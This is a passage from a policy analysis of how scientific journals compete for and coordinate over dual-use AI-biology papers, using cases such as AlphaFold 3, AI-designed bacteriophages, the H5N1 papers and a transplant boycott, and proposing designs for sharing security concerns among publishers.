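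Their result about identical participants is more optimistic than Weber's experiments, in which large groups of players with identical payoffs repeatedly failed to coordinate. Weber avoided this failure in some groups by starting with two players and gradually adding others until there were 12. When newcomers could see how the group had played, several groups kept the lowest choice above 1, and some reached the highest possible level. No group kept it above 1 if it began with 12 players or if its newcomers couldn't see the history.

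A coalition of publishers might grow in the same way, starting with a few that trust one another and showing newcomers a record of past refusals. But publishers that have not yet joined can print the paper at any time, whereas players waiting to join Weber's groups could not affect the result until they entered.

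## How do journals compete for landmark AI-biology papers?

A publisher has a reason to accept a dangerous paper that others have refused only if it wants the paper, as we assumed in the game with two publishers. Direct evidence that journals compete for landmark AI-biology papers is scarce, because editors keep submissions confidential and authors rarely reveal what a journal offered them. But the terms on which journals published these papers are public. In two well-known cases, 23 years apart, a leading journal relaxed its usual sharing rules for a company's paper.

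### What each side gains

Citations are the easiest gain to measure. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations that its papers from the previous two years receive in a year. If a journal publishes 1,000 papers a year and one of them collects 4,000 citations in a year, that paper alone adds 4,000/2,000 = 2 points. Nature and Science have impact factors of roughly 50. Papers on biological AI models can collect citations on this scale. The 2021 Nature paper on AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's earlier model for predicting protein structures, has collected tens of thousands of citations.

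Journals also gain press attention, even if a preprint has already drawn some. Science published a paper on AI-designed viruses on 6 August 2026, eleven months after the preprint appeared. The New York Times (2026) and Axios' *Now AI can create new viruses* (2026) still covered it that day, and Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) followed within hours. A journal that regularly publishes such results also becomes the obvious place to submit the next one.

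Authors want a journal to certify that experts have checked their work, and they want the prestige that helps with jobs, grants and investors. James Fraser, who chairs a bioengineering department at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), told the biotechnology magazine GEN that many companies also seek Nature's "stamp" of approval. But a company can publish on its own site instead, which gives it more bargaining power with journals. Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company for drug discovery, described its IsoDDE system in a technical paper that, according to Scientific American, offers little insight into how to achieve similar results.

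### The human genome papers

In 2000 two groups were racing to publish the human genome. One was an international public consortium that released its data as it went. The other was Celera Genomics, a company led by the biologist Craig Venter, which planned to sell access to its data. Journals normally expected authors to deposit DNA sequences in GenBank or an equivalent public database, where anyone could download and reuse them.

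Science's editors let Celera keep its data on its own website. Academic researchers could download a limited amount for free if they did not redistribute it, while companies needed a separate agreement. Many scientists protested because they could not freely combine the data with other sequences and publish the result. The leaders of the public consortium had considered publishing alongside Celera in Science, but they took their paper to Nature, which published it on 15 February 2001, a day before Celera's paper came out in Science.

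Science relaxed a rule to get one landmark paper and lost another as a result. Competition can therefore push a journal's standards up as well as down, because authors who care about a rule may avoid a journal that waives it. This pressure was unusually strong in 2001 because the two papers described the same genome and were ready at the same time, which isn't the case for most landmark papers.

Science made a similar exception in 2002 for the Swiss company Syngenta's draft of the rice genome. The following year, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that authors in companies and universities should meet the same standards for sharing. Celera agreed to put its human data in GenBank in 2005, after the data had lost most of their commercial value. The dispute was about who owned the data rather than whether they could be misused.

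### AlphaFold 3 without its code

Nature made a comparable exception in 2024 for AlphaFold 3, a model useful in drug discovery because it predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) described the model in Nature on 8 May. DeepMind had released the code of AlphaFold 2, but this time it gave researchers only pseudocode (an outline of the algorithms that a programmer must still turn into a working program) and a free website for non-commercial use. The website at first allowed ten predictions a day and accepted only a fixed list of small molecules.

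Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia, one of the paper's reviewers, repeatedly asked for the code during the review and did not get it. According to GEN, he told Nature's editors that publishing without the code would be a mistake. The editors did not give him the revised manuscript to review, although he contacted them several times before publication.

Dunbrack and nine other scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, then wrote an open letter to Nature titled *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They complained that the journal had failed to enforce its own written policies on sharing code with reviewers and readers. Outsiders could not test one of the paper's central claims, about molecules resembling new drugs, because the website did not accept such molecules. The ten scientists thought the paper disclosed enough for an announcement on a company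 website but not enough for a scientific paper. By the end of May more than 1,000 people had signed the letter.

Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision in a statement quoted in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*. She said that authors sometimes cannot share code or data openly, and that Nature's editors consider many factors, including "the potential implications for biosecurity". When authors cannot share code or data, the editors ask for an alternative such as pseudocode. In a 22 May editorial, Nature's editors also said it was important to work with company scientists and persuade them to publish, because private companies fund most of the world's research and never submit much of it to peer review.

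This is close to an open admission of bargaining. If Nature had insisted on the code, DeepMind could have put the paper on its own site without outside review. Critics said that peer review without the code was worth much less. Anshul Kundaje, a geneticist at Stanford University, called the paper an advertisement. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, told GEN that Nature seemed to apply a double standard, since it expects academics to provide their source code.

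DeepMind's explanation for withholding AlphaFold 3's code was largely commercial. Pushmeet Kohli, a DeepMind vice-president, said the company had to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic's ability to pursue drug discovery, as The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) reports. John Jumper, a senior author of the paper, told journalists that the developers had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed any added risk of bioweapons. Fortune (2024) mentioned the web-only access alongside Jumper's remarks, so safety may have played some part. But ASBMB's opinion piece *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* points out that DeepMind never gave biosecurity as its reason for withholding the code.

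Within a week of publication, after more than 500 people had signed the letter, DeepMind and Isomorphic announced that they would release the model for academic use within six months. They published the code on 11 November 2024 under a licence that Elofsson's *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* describes as non-commercial. Researchers had to request the weights through a form, and Tom (2024) wrote on a UCSF mailing list that approval took two to three days. Nature published an addendum to the paper on 27 November. The timing suggests that the scientists who signed had more influence on the terms than the reviewer or the editors did.

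The case shows that authors can negotiate the conditions of publication when a journal wants their paper. DeepMind wanted to share less than the journal expected under its policy. An editor worried about misuse would also want less shared, so the case does not show what would happen in a security dispute. A company with trade secrets might gladly agree to share less, but a university group that had promised its funders and colleagues to release everything would be harder to persuade.

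Secrecy around AlphaFold 3 also delayed open access to its capability by only about six months. AlQuraishi's group began to rebuild the model from the published pseudocode within weeks. In November 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, a similar model of about the same accuracy, with open code and weights. Publishing such detailed pseudocode would have largely defeated any attempt to keep a dangerous capability out of circulation.

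### The AI-designed viruses

A team at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo 2 and its predecessor, Evo 1, to design whole bacteriophage genomes. They posted their results on bioRxiv in September 2025 as *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*. The journal Science published the peer-reviewed version, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, by King, Driscoll and colleagues, on 6 August 2026.

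Science received the manuscript on 12 September 2025, the same date that appears in the preprint's bioRxiv identifier. The editors therefore had at most a few days to ask the authors to keep the paper private. They accepted it nearly nine months later, on 2 June 2026. Pappas points out in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* that other researchers had by then already adapted the openly available model for other tasks.

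After eleven months, the editors could still decide whether to give the work Science's endorsement, and could ask for better evidence or more cautious claims. The word "novel" disappeared from the title between the preprint and the journal version, though nobody has said whether the editors, the reviewers or the authors removed it. The final version also discusses biosecurity and advises groups who design whole genomes to consult safety and security professionals throughout a project. Its supplement includes the reporting checklist, which covers dual-use oversight.

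The editors had little say over the release of the models. King and colleagues link to the code, the training data and the weights of the versions of Evo they had adapted for phages, all of which anyone can download. Their reference list dates the training data archive to 2025 and the code archive to 2026. If some of the code was new in 2026, Science could have asked them to withhold it.

Alongside the paper, Science published a commentary by Thomas Inglesby, the critic of the horsepox paper, and Moritz Hanke, a colleague at Johns Hopkins University. They commended Evo's developers for keeping human viruses out of the training data, but warned that someone could partly undo this protection by training the models further on data from pathogens. According to passages quoted in Kovac's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*, it is unclear how easy this would be and how far it would restore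 the missing abilities. Xinhua reports that Inglesby and Hanke also called for a legal requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA, so that protection would not depend on voluntary safeguards. Printing a warning beside the paper did not put Science at a disadvantage to other journals, whereas refusing the paper would have.

Other commentators were more alarmed. Landymore, in *Going Viral*, asked about bioweapons within about a week of the preprint, and Axios wrote of a "nightmare scenario" on the day the journal published the paper. Simon Clarke, a microbiologist at the University of Reading, told the Science Media Centre, a British charity that gathers expert comment for journalists, that the technology to generate fitter viruses now existed. Clarke praised the team's restraint but saw no guarantee that others would be so careful. Hanke told The New York Times that the researchers "don't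 get any guidance from anywhere" on what precautions to take.

Sceptics point to how closely the designs resemble natural viruses. The team used a well-studied phage called ΦX174 as a template, and the new viruses were more than 90% similar to known ones. Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at the University of Oxford, told The New York Times that they were not radically new creations. *Guess I was wrong about AIxBio risks*, an online post, had an alarmed first version that its writer withdrew after realising how similar the viruses were. But King and colleagues note that one of their genomes is about 93% similar to its nearest known relatives, and under some guidelines anything below 95% counts as a new species of phage.

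The models' designs also failed far more often than they worked. The New York Times reports that Evo generated 700,000 candidates, of which the team made and tested 285. Sixteen (5.6%) of those worked. Simon Jackson, who leads a phage-therapy group at Waikato University in New Zealand, told the Science Media Centre that half of the working phages had acquired mutations, so natural evolution had helped to finish the designs. Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, thought the risk was lower than with ordinary chatbots because somebody must test each genome in a laboratory.

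The sceptics are right that this experiment does not show that a model can design a virus that infects people, let alone one that spreads easily. The low success rate is less reassuring about later work, since a team that can run a few hundred tests needs only one design to succeed. Testing a human virus would be much harder and more dangerous than testing a phage on harmless bacteria, but the extra difficulty comes from the laboratory work rather than any limit on the software. An editor could reasonably have concluded that this paper was safe to publish and that a similar one on animal viruses would not be.

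Some people in publishing think openness is the safer policy. BMJ Group, which publishes medical journals, ran a piece on its website titled *Developments in AI designed viruses demonstrate why such research must be done in the open*. If Science's editors had refused the phage paper, it would have had a good chance of being published elsewhere. While Science was handling it, Nature published two other papers by members of the same team. One was on Evo 2, and the other, *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*, introduced Evo 1.5.

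### Do the terms differ between journals?

If competition were weakening the conditions journals set, authors might get looser terms from one leading journal than from another. The table compares seven prominent papers, including two on models not discussed earlier. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, designs proteins, and DeepMind's AlphaGenome predicts the effects of changes in DNA.

| Model and developer | Preprint | Journal version | Terms for code and weights |
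|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 1 (Arc Institute and Stanford) | February 2024 | Science, November 2024 | Open |
| AlphaFold 3 (DeepMind and Isomorphic) | None | Nature, May 2024 | Website only at first; from November 2024, code for non-commercial use and weights for academics on request |
| ESM3 (EvolutionaryScale) | July 2024 | Science, January 2025 | Code and smallest model's weights for non-commercial use; larger models only through the company's service |
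| Evo 1.5 (Arc Institute and Stanford) | December 2024 | Nature, November 2025 | Open |
| Evo 2 (Arc Institute, NVIDIA and others) | February 2025 | Nature, March 2026 | Open |
| AlphaGenome (DeepMind) | June 2025 | Nature, January 2026 | Online service at first; later, code and weights for non-commercial use |
| Evo models adapted for phages (Arc Institute and Stanford) | September 2025 | Science, August 2026 | Open |

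The terms on which a model is released depend far more on the developer than on the journal. The Arc Institute's researchers published two of these papers in Science and two in Nature, and released their models openly each time. Companies that published in either journal kept some control over their models. Neither journal appears more lenient than the other, so the table doesn't show that competition lowers or raises the journals' conditions.

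Two models became more open around or after journal publication. DeepMind opened AlphaFold 3 after the protest, and released AlphaGenome's code and weights when the journal version came out. Nature may have encouraged the AlphaGenome release, but DeepMind had said at the preprint stage that it planned one. For the other models, journal publication seems to have changed little about who could use them.

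The table would look much the same if competition had led journals to loosen their conditions before any of these papers arrived. Suppose the editors of Nature and Science would each like companies to release everything, but expect the other journal to accept less. Neither would insist on full release, and their terms would match. The table also leaves out any paper that a journal lost by asking for too much, since nobody outside the journal would know of the request. Seven papers, four of them from overlapping teams, are too few to settle whether competition loosens conditions.

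Better evidence would come from a paper whose authors rejected one journal's conditions and then published in a rival on easier terms. No such case seems to be on public record for an AI-biology paper. The genome dispute comes closest, but the public consortium left Science because of the terms the journal had given someone else. Editors and authors who negotiated over landmark papers could describe those negotiations to a researcher in confidence, much as authors described their rejections in the tracing surveys.

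Preprints weaken whatever bargaining power the journals have. Six of the seven papers were public for six to thirteen months before the journal version appeared. For the four open models, the authors had usually released the weights by then, so it was too late for managed access. Only the AlphaFold 3 paper first appeared in a journal, though Wankowicz and colleagues point out that its developers had already previewed the work on a company website.

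No journal is known to have imposed a security restriction on any of these papers. Evo's developers themselves chose to leave out dangerous viruses, and EvolutionaryScale likewise removed viral sequences from the training data of its open model. Science has shown that it will publish a paper with restricted materials when the authors want that, as it did in 2025 with Microsoft's Paraphrase Project. It would be harder for an editor to demand managed access from an unwilling team. The Arc Institute's researchers have published open models in both leading journals, so the first journal to set such a condition would be asking them for something its main rival had not required.

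## When have rival publishers acted together?

Science and Nature are known to have held back papers together on security grounds only once, in the winter of 2011–12, and both published them in full within seven months. Other joint efforts by publishers include a general statement on security, a boycott of research that might have used executed prisoners' organs, and a refusal by four orthopaedic journals to consider clinical papers already posted as preprints. None of these efforts kept a dangerous paper out of print for good. They involved anywhere from two journals to well over a hundred, and some rules were much easier to check than others. Those differences explain a good deal about which efforts worked.

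### The editors' statement of 2003

In autumn 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to members of the US Congress and the media. Australian researchers had published their mousepox paper earlier that year, and critics began to ask whether biology journals were helping terrorists. The American Society for Microbiology urged the US National Academy of Sciences to bring together publishers, scientists and security experts, and the Academy held a one-day workshop in Washington on 9 January 2003. The next day a group of journal editors, joined by some scientists and officials, met separately to look for a common approach.

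The outcome was the *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003). It lists 32 people, half of whom were then editing journals, including Nature, Science and the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS). The others included scientists, government officials and a representative of the American Library Association. Park's *New standards for publication of sensitive research* reported its release on 15 February 2003. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) mistakenly gives the year as 2004.

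The publishers agreed that an editor may occasionally conclude that a paper's potential harm outweighs its benefits, and that the paper should then "be modified, or not be published". Each editor would make that judgement alone. The signatories made no promise about papers that another journal had refused, and they admitted that they could not capture the dangerous information "with lists or definitions". Their agreement was much weaker than the one described in Hagmann's *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research*, which said the publishers had committed themselves to rejecting data that could be misused for bioterror attacks. Hagmann also reported that some observers thought the editors were trying to head off heavy-handed regulation by the US government.

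Such a promise is hard to break. Thomas Inglesby and Ronald Atlas both signed it, and both acted consistently with it fifteen years later, when Inglesby tried to stop PLOS ONE from publishing the horsepox paper and Atlas sat on the PLOS committee that cleared it.

Two papers tested the statement in 2005. PNAS had already sent reporters proofs of its paper on contaminating the American milk supply when a US health official objected. The journal delayed the paper and met government representatives, and the Academy's council then decided to publish it as originally accepted. The new National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, approved Science's paper on the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus but suggested changes to the text. According to the National Academies, Science published the paper without them. The editors of both journals had signed the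 statement, which required only that they weigh the risks, and both journals had done so.

Signatories whose journals had no procedure for reviewing security concerns promised to set one up promptly and tell their readers and authors about it. This was the one promise that outsiders could check, but nobody seems to have audited it. Resnik's survey, which Holtcamp reported nine years later, can't show whether the signatories kept the promise, because it sampled journals at random and most of those journals' editors were not signatories. In 2017 the National Academies found that journals still had no agreed guidelines for deciding when to modify or refuse a paper.

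### The bird-flu papers

The statement may have been most useful as something for editors to cite when a difficult paper arrived. Science cited it in December 2011, in a dispute over two studies of H5N1 bird flu. The virus has killed many of the people known to have caught it but does not spread easily between people. Two teams had altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu might spread in people. Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had sent its paper to Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin had sent a similar one to Nature.

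On 30 November 2011 the NSABB asked Science to delete details of the methods and specific mutations, and it put the request in writing the next day, according to Bionity's *U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommends Science to publish*. The board made the same recommendation about Kawaoka's paper. The board could only advise, but the US government had funded both studies, so the authors had good reason to listen. CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* quoted Fouchier's colleague Albert Osterhaus as saying the team had "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper. Nature's editor-in-chief, Philip Campbell, called the recommendation unprecedented.

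Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reports that both editors reserved judgement on leaving out the details until the government explained how genuine researchers would obtain them. Science, in a statement quoted in National Geographic's *Should the new flu stay secret?*, asked for a written, transparent plan to give the details to every responsible scientist who requested them for public-health work. Because both journals demanded this kind of managed access, the government could not settle with the less demanding one.

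In February 2012, Science's editor-in-chief, Bruce Alberts, said the two journals were working closely with each other and with the authorities. They had expected to print partial versions in March, but the government never found a workable way to send the withheld details across borders. Deleting the details also created a legal problem. Basic research is normally exempt from export controls if the researchers share it freely, but a paper with parts missing no longer qualified, so US and Dutch controls took effect, according to CIDRAP News' *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012).

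On 30 March the NSABB heard revised reports from both authors and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. Michael Imperiale, a board member, told Nature that the lack of any way to share the details selectively was a major factor. Without one, the members had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing, so the reversal does not show that the board had come to think the details were harmless.

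The US National Institutes of Health accepted the new advice on 20 April, and Nature published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. But the Dutch health minister had told parliament on 7 March that Fouchier needed an export permit to send the details of his work outside the European Union, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012). Fouchier at one point vowed to submit the paper without a permit, but then applied for one under protest. The government granted it on 27 April, CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reported. Science published the paper on 22 June, after further peer review, in a free-to-read issue devoted to H5N1.

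A Dutch court later upheld the licence requirement, but an appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015 on procedural grounds. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) asks whether this sent the debate back to the beginning. The requirement applied wherever outside the European Union Fouchier wanted to send the details, whereas an editor controls only one journal.

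The two journals held the papers for as long as the board asked. The delay was about five months at Nature and nearly seven at Science, slightly less than the typical delay from one ordinary rejection. Some of the delay would have happened anyway, because the authors were revising and the reviewers had not finished.

Waiting was also unusually easy. Each journal had one of the two papers, both journals had received the same request within days of each other, and each could follow the other's actions in the news. The authors had reluctantly agreed to the cuts, and in January leading flu researchers had announced a voluntary pause in experiments of this kind. A permanent refusal would have been much harder to maintain, because Fouchier had been ready to defy his own government and would hardly have accepted a journal's decision as final.

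### The transplant boycott

For many years, surgeons in China transplanted organs from executed prisoners. International professional standards forbid journals to publish research that uses such organs or lacks the donors' consent. In 2011, a group writing in The Lancet called for a boycott of Chinese transplant research, covering conference papers, journal articles and collaborations, unless someone could verify that the organs had not come from executed prisoners. The Danish news site Globalnyt quotes the appeal in *Organtransplantationer fra henrettede fanger udfordrer menneskerettigheder*.

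At least one journal, the Journal of Clinical Investigation, acted quickly. In January 2012 Caplan, Rockman and Turka announced in *Editorial position on publishing articles on human organ transplantation* that it would no longer consider work on transplants in China without an attestation that the organs did not come from executed prisoners. They would apply the same rule to any other country shown to be killing prisoners for their organs. They did not expect a boycott by their journal and its peers to end the practice by itself, but hoped the attention would push China towards a better system.

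Seven years later Wendy Rogers, a bioethicist at Macquarie University in Sydney, and several colleagues published a review in the journal BMJ Open of 445 English-language papers on people who had received hearts, livers or lungs in China. The papers dated from January 2000 to April 2017 and reported 85,477 transplants. According to Rogers and her co-author Matthew Robertson in The Medical Republic's *Whose hearts, livers and lungs are transplanted in China?*, the researchers did not say in 92.5% of the papers whether the organs had come from executed prisoners, and in 99% they did not say whether the donors had consented.

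An unreported source does not prove that the organs came from prisoners. But in 19 papers, researchers described organs transplanted before 2010 as voluntary donations, although China had no volunteer programme for deceased donors until a pilot began that year. Rogers chairs the advisory committee of a group that campaigns against transplant abuse in China, so she is not neutral, but anyone can check the count against the papers.

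The review is a limited measure of leakage for two reasons. Many of the papers came out before the 2011 appeal, so they could not have breached it, although they may have breached the older professional standards. A search of published papers also can't show which of them another journal had refused. The count therefore shows how much research of this kind journals published overall, not how often one journal's boycott sent a paper to another.

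Two of the journals that published such papers, Transplantation and the American Journal of Transplantation, had explicit policies against research that used prisoners' organs. They may have accepted the papers because routine checks did not reveal the problem. Of the papers, 73% reported approval from an ethics committee, which editors normally look for. An editor would have had to ask specifically about the donors, who were dead and were not the subjects of the study.

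The papers were also spread thinly across journals. Transplantation Proceedings had published 65 of them and PLOS ONE 20, which leaves 360 for the other 171 journals on the list, or about two each in 17 years. At that rate, an editor had little chance to learn what to look for. Competition probably explains less of this failure, since journals are unlikely to have competed for many of these papers. The failure is closer to the case in which an editor publishes because nobody has noticed a problem.

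Journals have been slow to correct the record. Soon after the review came out, PLOS ONE and Transplantation retracted 15 papers in about a month, according to Retraction Watch's *Stem cell researchers lose two more papers, making three*. The effort then stalled, and by October 2025 journals had retracted 44 of the 445 papers, or 10%, by the count in Retraction Watch's *Despite new retractions, suspect organ transplant papers remain in the literature* (2025). At least 17 others still carried only an expression of concern, which warns readers without withdrawing the paper.

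Rogers and her colleagues had not followed up with the journals, but in late 2024 and 2025 a volunteer, Simone Francis, emailed every journal on the list. Some never replied, but Rogers thinks the emails may explain a recent rise in retractions. Thirteen notices in 2025 cited the review, eight of them from one liver journal owned by Elsevier. The company attributed those eight to an approach by the campaigners in August 2023. It also said that each journal's editor-in-chief decides independently whether to retract. Even journals with the same owner did not act together, although Elsevier was investigating the papers across its titles.

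Retractions have continued into 2026. The notice for *Identification of Recurrence-Related MicroRNAs in Hepatocellular Carcinoma Following Liver Transplantation* concerns patients from 2002 to 2007, before the volunteer programme existed. The authors did not answer the publisher's questions about the donors, and the editors also found duplicated data in the figures. A late retraction can still mark research as unethical, but it would do far less to contain a hazardous method, because anyone who wanted the method would have had years to copy it.

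### Four journals against preprints

In January 2019 the editors-in-chief of four orthopaedic journals announced that they would refuse clinical research that had already been posted on a preprint server. They would also drop any paper posted during review. The joint editorial by Leopold, Haddad and colleagues (2019) covered The Bone & Joint Journal, edited in London, and three journals edited in the United States: The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery, the Journal of Orthopaedic Research, and Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research.

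The editors were worried about patients. A typical article in their journals drew dozens of comments from reviewers and 80 to 100 queries from editors, and a preprint would leave the uncorrected version online. They doubted that readers would fix the errors, since only 10% of papers on one established biomedical server had received comments (about 25% by a later, unpublished count). They also thought a few months' delay rarely mattered in surgery, and they offered a fast track for urgent findings.

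Each journal enforced the rule on its own submissions. This was fairly simple, because editors could search the main servers for a manuscript's title, and authors could comply by not posting. It also helped that most authors had not yet begun posting manuscripts, because medRxiv, the server for medical research, had not opened. Three of the four journals had jointly announced in 2017 that they would require randomised trials to be registered, so their editors already knew they could work together.

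An author who wanted to post a preprint could still choose another journal, since The Lancet and the BMJ accepted such papers. The refusal did not spread through medicine. Reuters Health's *Nearly all top journals now allow preprint posting* describes a later survey of 100 leading clinical journals, in which 86 had no restrictions on preprints, 13 decided case by case and one barred them completely. Harlan Krumholz, a co-author of the survey and a founder of medRxiv, said the pandemic had brought acceptance forward by five years. The four orthopaedic journals may since have relaxed their rule.

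The editors were trying to discourage the kind of early posting that can make a security refusal pointless, but security was not their reason. They exempted laboratory research without human subjects, so the rule would not have covered the horsepox experiment or a genome model.

### The WHO meeting of 2025

Publishers discussed dangerous papers again at the WHO meeting on 30 September 2025. The 2003 signatories had mentioned "electronic posting" only as one of several ways scientists communicate. In 2025 a preprint publisher took part, and the participants discussed sensitive data and code as separate topics.

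According to WHO's summary, the participants called for more consistent assessments across journals, more expertise in emerging fields, better education, stronger management of sensitive data and code, and continued collaboration. WHO has no power to make journals follow these recommendations. The participants were still struggling with differing definitions of dual-use research, a problem the editors in Washington had put off 22 years earlier.

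More uniform assessments would help when two journals reach opposite decisions only because they define the hazard differently. But every journal could then miss a hazard that the common criteria left out. That risk is greatest in fields such as AI, where the participants said assessment was becoming more complex.

The meeting does not seem to have led to a joint rule or shared criteria. WHO has since published questions and answers on dual-use research, which list publishers and editors among those who share responsibility for governing it. It also offers an online course of about three hours, which the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, advertises to publishers as well as researchers and officials. openRxiv has published an account of how it screens preprints. Each of these may improve decisions at a particular outlet, but none covers what an editor should do with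 a paper that a rival has refused.

### Why some efforts worked better

The number of journals mattered a lot. Two journals held the bird-flu papers, and four agreed on the orthopaedic rule. The transplant papers had appeared in 173 journals, most of which had made no promise to one another. This pattern fits Weber's experiments, in which pairs coordinated easily and large groups seldom did. The orthopaedic alliance also grew in roughly the way that worked best in those experiments, with a small group acting together before it added a member.

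Size can't be the whole explanation, because some large groups have succeeded. The best-known success is a rule that leading medical journals have applied since 2005. They consider a clinical trial only if its investigators registered it publicly before enrolling patients. Such rules work partly because an editor can check compliance in a few minutes without judging the research itself. To apply the 2003 statement, an editor had to judge how much a paper might help a terrorist, and two careful people could disagree. The transplant rule fell in between. Its wording was clear enough, but an editor in another country couldn't inspect the hospital records needed to check compliance.

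It also helps if authors can comply easily. A surgeon who wants to publish in an orthopaedic journal can wait before posting a paper. A group whose manuscript is mainly about a hazardous finding can't easily remove that finding, and may prefer to look for another journal. Fouchier and Kawaoka did agree to cut details from their papers, but on the understanding that other scientists could still get them. When that proved impossible, the compromise failed, even though both journals had kept to it.

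In two of these efforts, someone outside the journals gave editors information they would not otherwise have had. The NSABB told Science and Nature of the same concern at about the same time, so neither had to guess what its rival knew. Francis did something similar on a smaller scale by emailing each editor a complaint about particular papers rather than a general appeal to be careful.

None of these efforts conflicted much with a journal's self-interest. The orthopaedic editors risked losing some ordinary papers, and Science and Nature were each waiting to publish a bird-flu paper. No editor turned down a landmark paper for the common good and then saw a rival publish it. That might have happened if the NSABB had kept to its first advice and Fouchier had offered the full text to a third journal. That journal's editor would have been free to accept it, and the only obstacle would have been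 the Dutch licence.

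## Which forms of coordination could work?

If the bird-flu authors had taken their full text to a third journal in 2012, its editor would have known about the dispute from the news, but editors usually know nothing about a refused paper's history. Some forms of coordination would give them that history. Others would push journals that never check for misuse to start checking, or give authors a reason to stay with the journal that raised the concern. Each design in the table closes only one route to publication.

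| Design | Who must agree | Route it closes | Route it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common criteria and one author declaration | Journals that adopt the form | A journal that never thinks about misuse | An editor who sees the risk and accepts it |
| Publisher-wide policy | One publisher | A sister journal | A competitor |
| Shared record of security concerns | Publishers that use the same checking service | A competitor that hasn't heard of the concern | Outlets outside the service |
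| Agreement among preprint servers | Four organisations | A second preprint server | Personal websites and sites that host code or models |
| Conditions set by indexes and editors' bodies | A few indexes or associations | Indexed journals with no policy | Unindexed outlets, and journals that ignore their own policy |
| Common rules with AI conferences | Conference boards and publishers | A conference with no check for biological misuse | Smaller meetings and company websites |
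| Managed access | The authors, one journal and a custodian | The authors' main reason to leave | Full release by authors who insist on it |

### One declaration for every journal

Authors could fill in a single short form about misuse and attach it to the manuscript wherever they send it. Smith and Sandbrink proposed something similar for preprint servers and for the repositories that store data, code and protocols. To post their work, authors would have to either declare that it had no dual-use potential under a list of criteria or have done something to reduce the risk. The International Genetically Engineered Machine competition, in which student teams build biological systems, already requires a safety and security form.

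Authors who have never thought about misuse will tick "no", so the form should ask for facts instead of judgements. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* criticises US policies that ask scientists whether they can "reasonably anticipate" that an experiment will make a pathogen more infectious. It argues for rules that name the virus families, the characteristics under study and the quantity of data. A form for an AI-biology paper could ask three questions that a machine-learning researcher can answer without knowing anything about biological weapons: whether the training data included viruses that infect people, whether the weights are already public, and whether another outlet has raised a security concern.

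The question about other outlets would fill the largest gap in what the second editor knows. Some authors would lie, but a false answer on a signed form gives a journal grounds for a misconduct inquiry. Authors currently break no rule by saying nothing.

Journals would find it harder to agree on what an editor should do with the answers. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) could be a starting point. It sets out a structured way to weigh disclosure against secrecy, which is to be revised as science and threats change. Journals could instead share only the questions and leave the decision to each editor. An editor who understood the danger and still thought the paper worth publishing could then publish it, so a common form would mainly help with hazards that nobody has noticed. The form should end with an open question,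 and journals should update it often, so that they don't all miss the same hazard.

### Policies that follow a paper within one publisher

A publisher can stop a refused paper from moving to one of its sister journals without involving anyone else. When an editor records a security refusal, the submission system would stop offering the authors an automatic transfer. If they submitted to a sister journal anyway, the system would match the manuscript to the copy the publisher already holds and send the new editor the security review.

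Journals have shared peer reviews with each other before. The Scientist's *BMC Biology Shares Rejected Papers’ Peer Reviews with Other Journals* describes a scheme that excluded papers rejected for unsound science. Authors worried that editors who knew a paper had been rejected would be less likely to accept it. BMC Biology's chief editor, Mirna Kvajo, hoped that sharing reviews would remove the stigma of rejection.

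A security review is much more likely to discourage the next editor from accepting the paper, which is partly its purpose. To keep this fair, the publisher could send the authors' reply with the review and let the second editor reach a different conclusion, especially if the paper has changed. If the first editor objected only to the release of the weights and the authors have since agreed to restrict them, a sister journal may be a very good place to publish the paper.

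One mistaken refusal could also count against the authors at thousands of journals, so they would need some way to appeal. They could still submit to a competing publisher, which limits both the damage from a mistake and what the policy can achieve.

### A shared record of security concerns

Publishers already compare submissions with one another, though they do it to catch fraud. STM, the International Association of Scientific, Technical and Medical Publishers, runs the Integrity Hub, an online service that checks manuscripts for signs of misconduct. Its main targets are paper mills, businesses that produce fake research and sell it to people who need publications. Mills often send the same manuscript to several journals at once because they know that publishers rarely share information about submissions. In October 2023, STM began a pilot to detect such duplicates across publishers, and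 IEEE, IOP Publishing, Sage and Taylor & Francis were among the first to join (STM, 2023).

The Hub has grown quickly. In May 2024 its product director reported in *The Research Integrity Hub* (van Rossum, 2024) that the duplicate check covered about 20,000 manuscripts a month and found that just over 1% were duplicates. By September 2025 the Hub as a whole was screening 200,000 papers a month, and more than 50 publishers had built it into their editorial work (STM, 2026).

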